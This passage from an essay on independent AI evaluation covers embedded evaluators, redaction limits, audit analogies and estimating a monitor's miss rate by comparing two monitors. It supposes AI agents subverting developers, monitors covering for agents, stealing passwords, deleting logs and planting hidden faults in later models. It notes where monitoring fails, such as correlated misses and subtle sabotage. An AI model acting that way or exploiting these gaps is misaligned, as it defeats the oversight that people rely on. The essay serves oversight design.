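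Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developer, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Charnock and colleagues recommend making such placements permanent because developers constantly change their monitors and agents. They also want developers to give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and to explain any refusal.

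Independence is harder to secure. METR acknowledged this when describing its work with the four companies, each of which could withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the release of its confidential information. If companies with bad results are the ones that withdraw, readers will see only the good results. METR also wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with developers and that this affected how hard it resisted their redactions, so even an honest auditor in this position can be too lenient.

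Other industries use rules to weaken such ties. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar delay before evaluators join a developer's competitors, though mainly to protect trade secrets. Requiring developers to have audits would also help. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its AI safety law.

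Evaluators also need to be free to publish their findings. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, although it removed nothing. For a later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, METR had far more access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses this, as METR's agreement allowed, and Apollo can likewise describe the limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers know that evidence is missing but must still trust the evaluator's account of what it showed.

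Charnock and colleagues propose detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive details but not findings they merely disliked, and serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions about what to build.

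### When nobody can redo the work

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee auditors, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors select individual audits, go through the auditor's working papers and can redo parts of the work. In the 2024 inspections, they found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed, compared with 46% the year before. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The inspectors are peers of the auditors they inspect, and they find so many faults because a trained accountant can recalculate an estimate or trace a payment to its invoice without being more capable than the person who did the original work.

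Evaluators can check an AI monitor's work themselves as long as people can read a transcript and see whether the monitor judged it correctly. If an agent's work becomes too difficult for any person to follow, evaluators would need another AI system to redo the monitor's work. They could give the same transcripts to a second monitor, preferably from another developer, and compare the results. Suppose the first monitor finds 50 cases of misconduct and the second finds 60, with 40 cases on both lists. The first caught 40 of the second's 60 cases, so it seems to catch about two thirds of all cases. If its 50 cases are two thirds of the total, the total is about 75. Together, the monitors found 70 different cases, so both missed about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

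The estimate assumes that the two monitors miss cases independently. If both tend to miss the same ones, the true number will be higher than the estimate, which also leaves out any misconduct that neither can recognise. Two monitors that both cover for a certain kind of agent would still report many of the same faults in other agents, and this agreement would make the estimate look reassuring. The method also needs someone to confirm that the cases are real. A monitor can make this easier by pointing to a stolen password or a deleted log, but not when the misconduct is a subtly bad piece of research.

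Evaluators can still check much of what surrounds the monitor's judgment, including whether the monitor ran on every agent, whether training rewarded agents for how their reasoning looked, and whether anyone reviewed what the monitor flagged. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the stages in which a model summarises flagged conduct and a person reviews it. An evaluator could plant a known case of misconduct at the start of the process and check whether it reaches the human reviewer.

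People can also rely less on the monitor's judgment by limiting what an agent can do. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test the sandboxes and permissions that should restrain an agent when monitoring fails. People don't need to understand an agent's reasoning to investigate whether it can reach the internet. But these limits do little about harm that an agent can do through its assigned work. An agent that helps design the next model doesn't need internet access to give that model a hidden fault.
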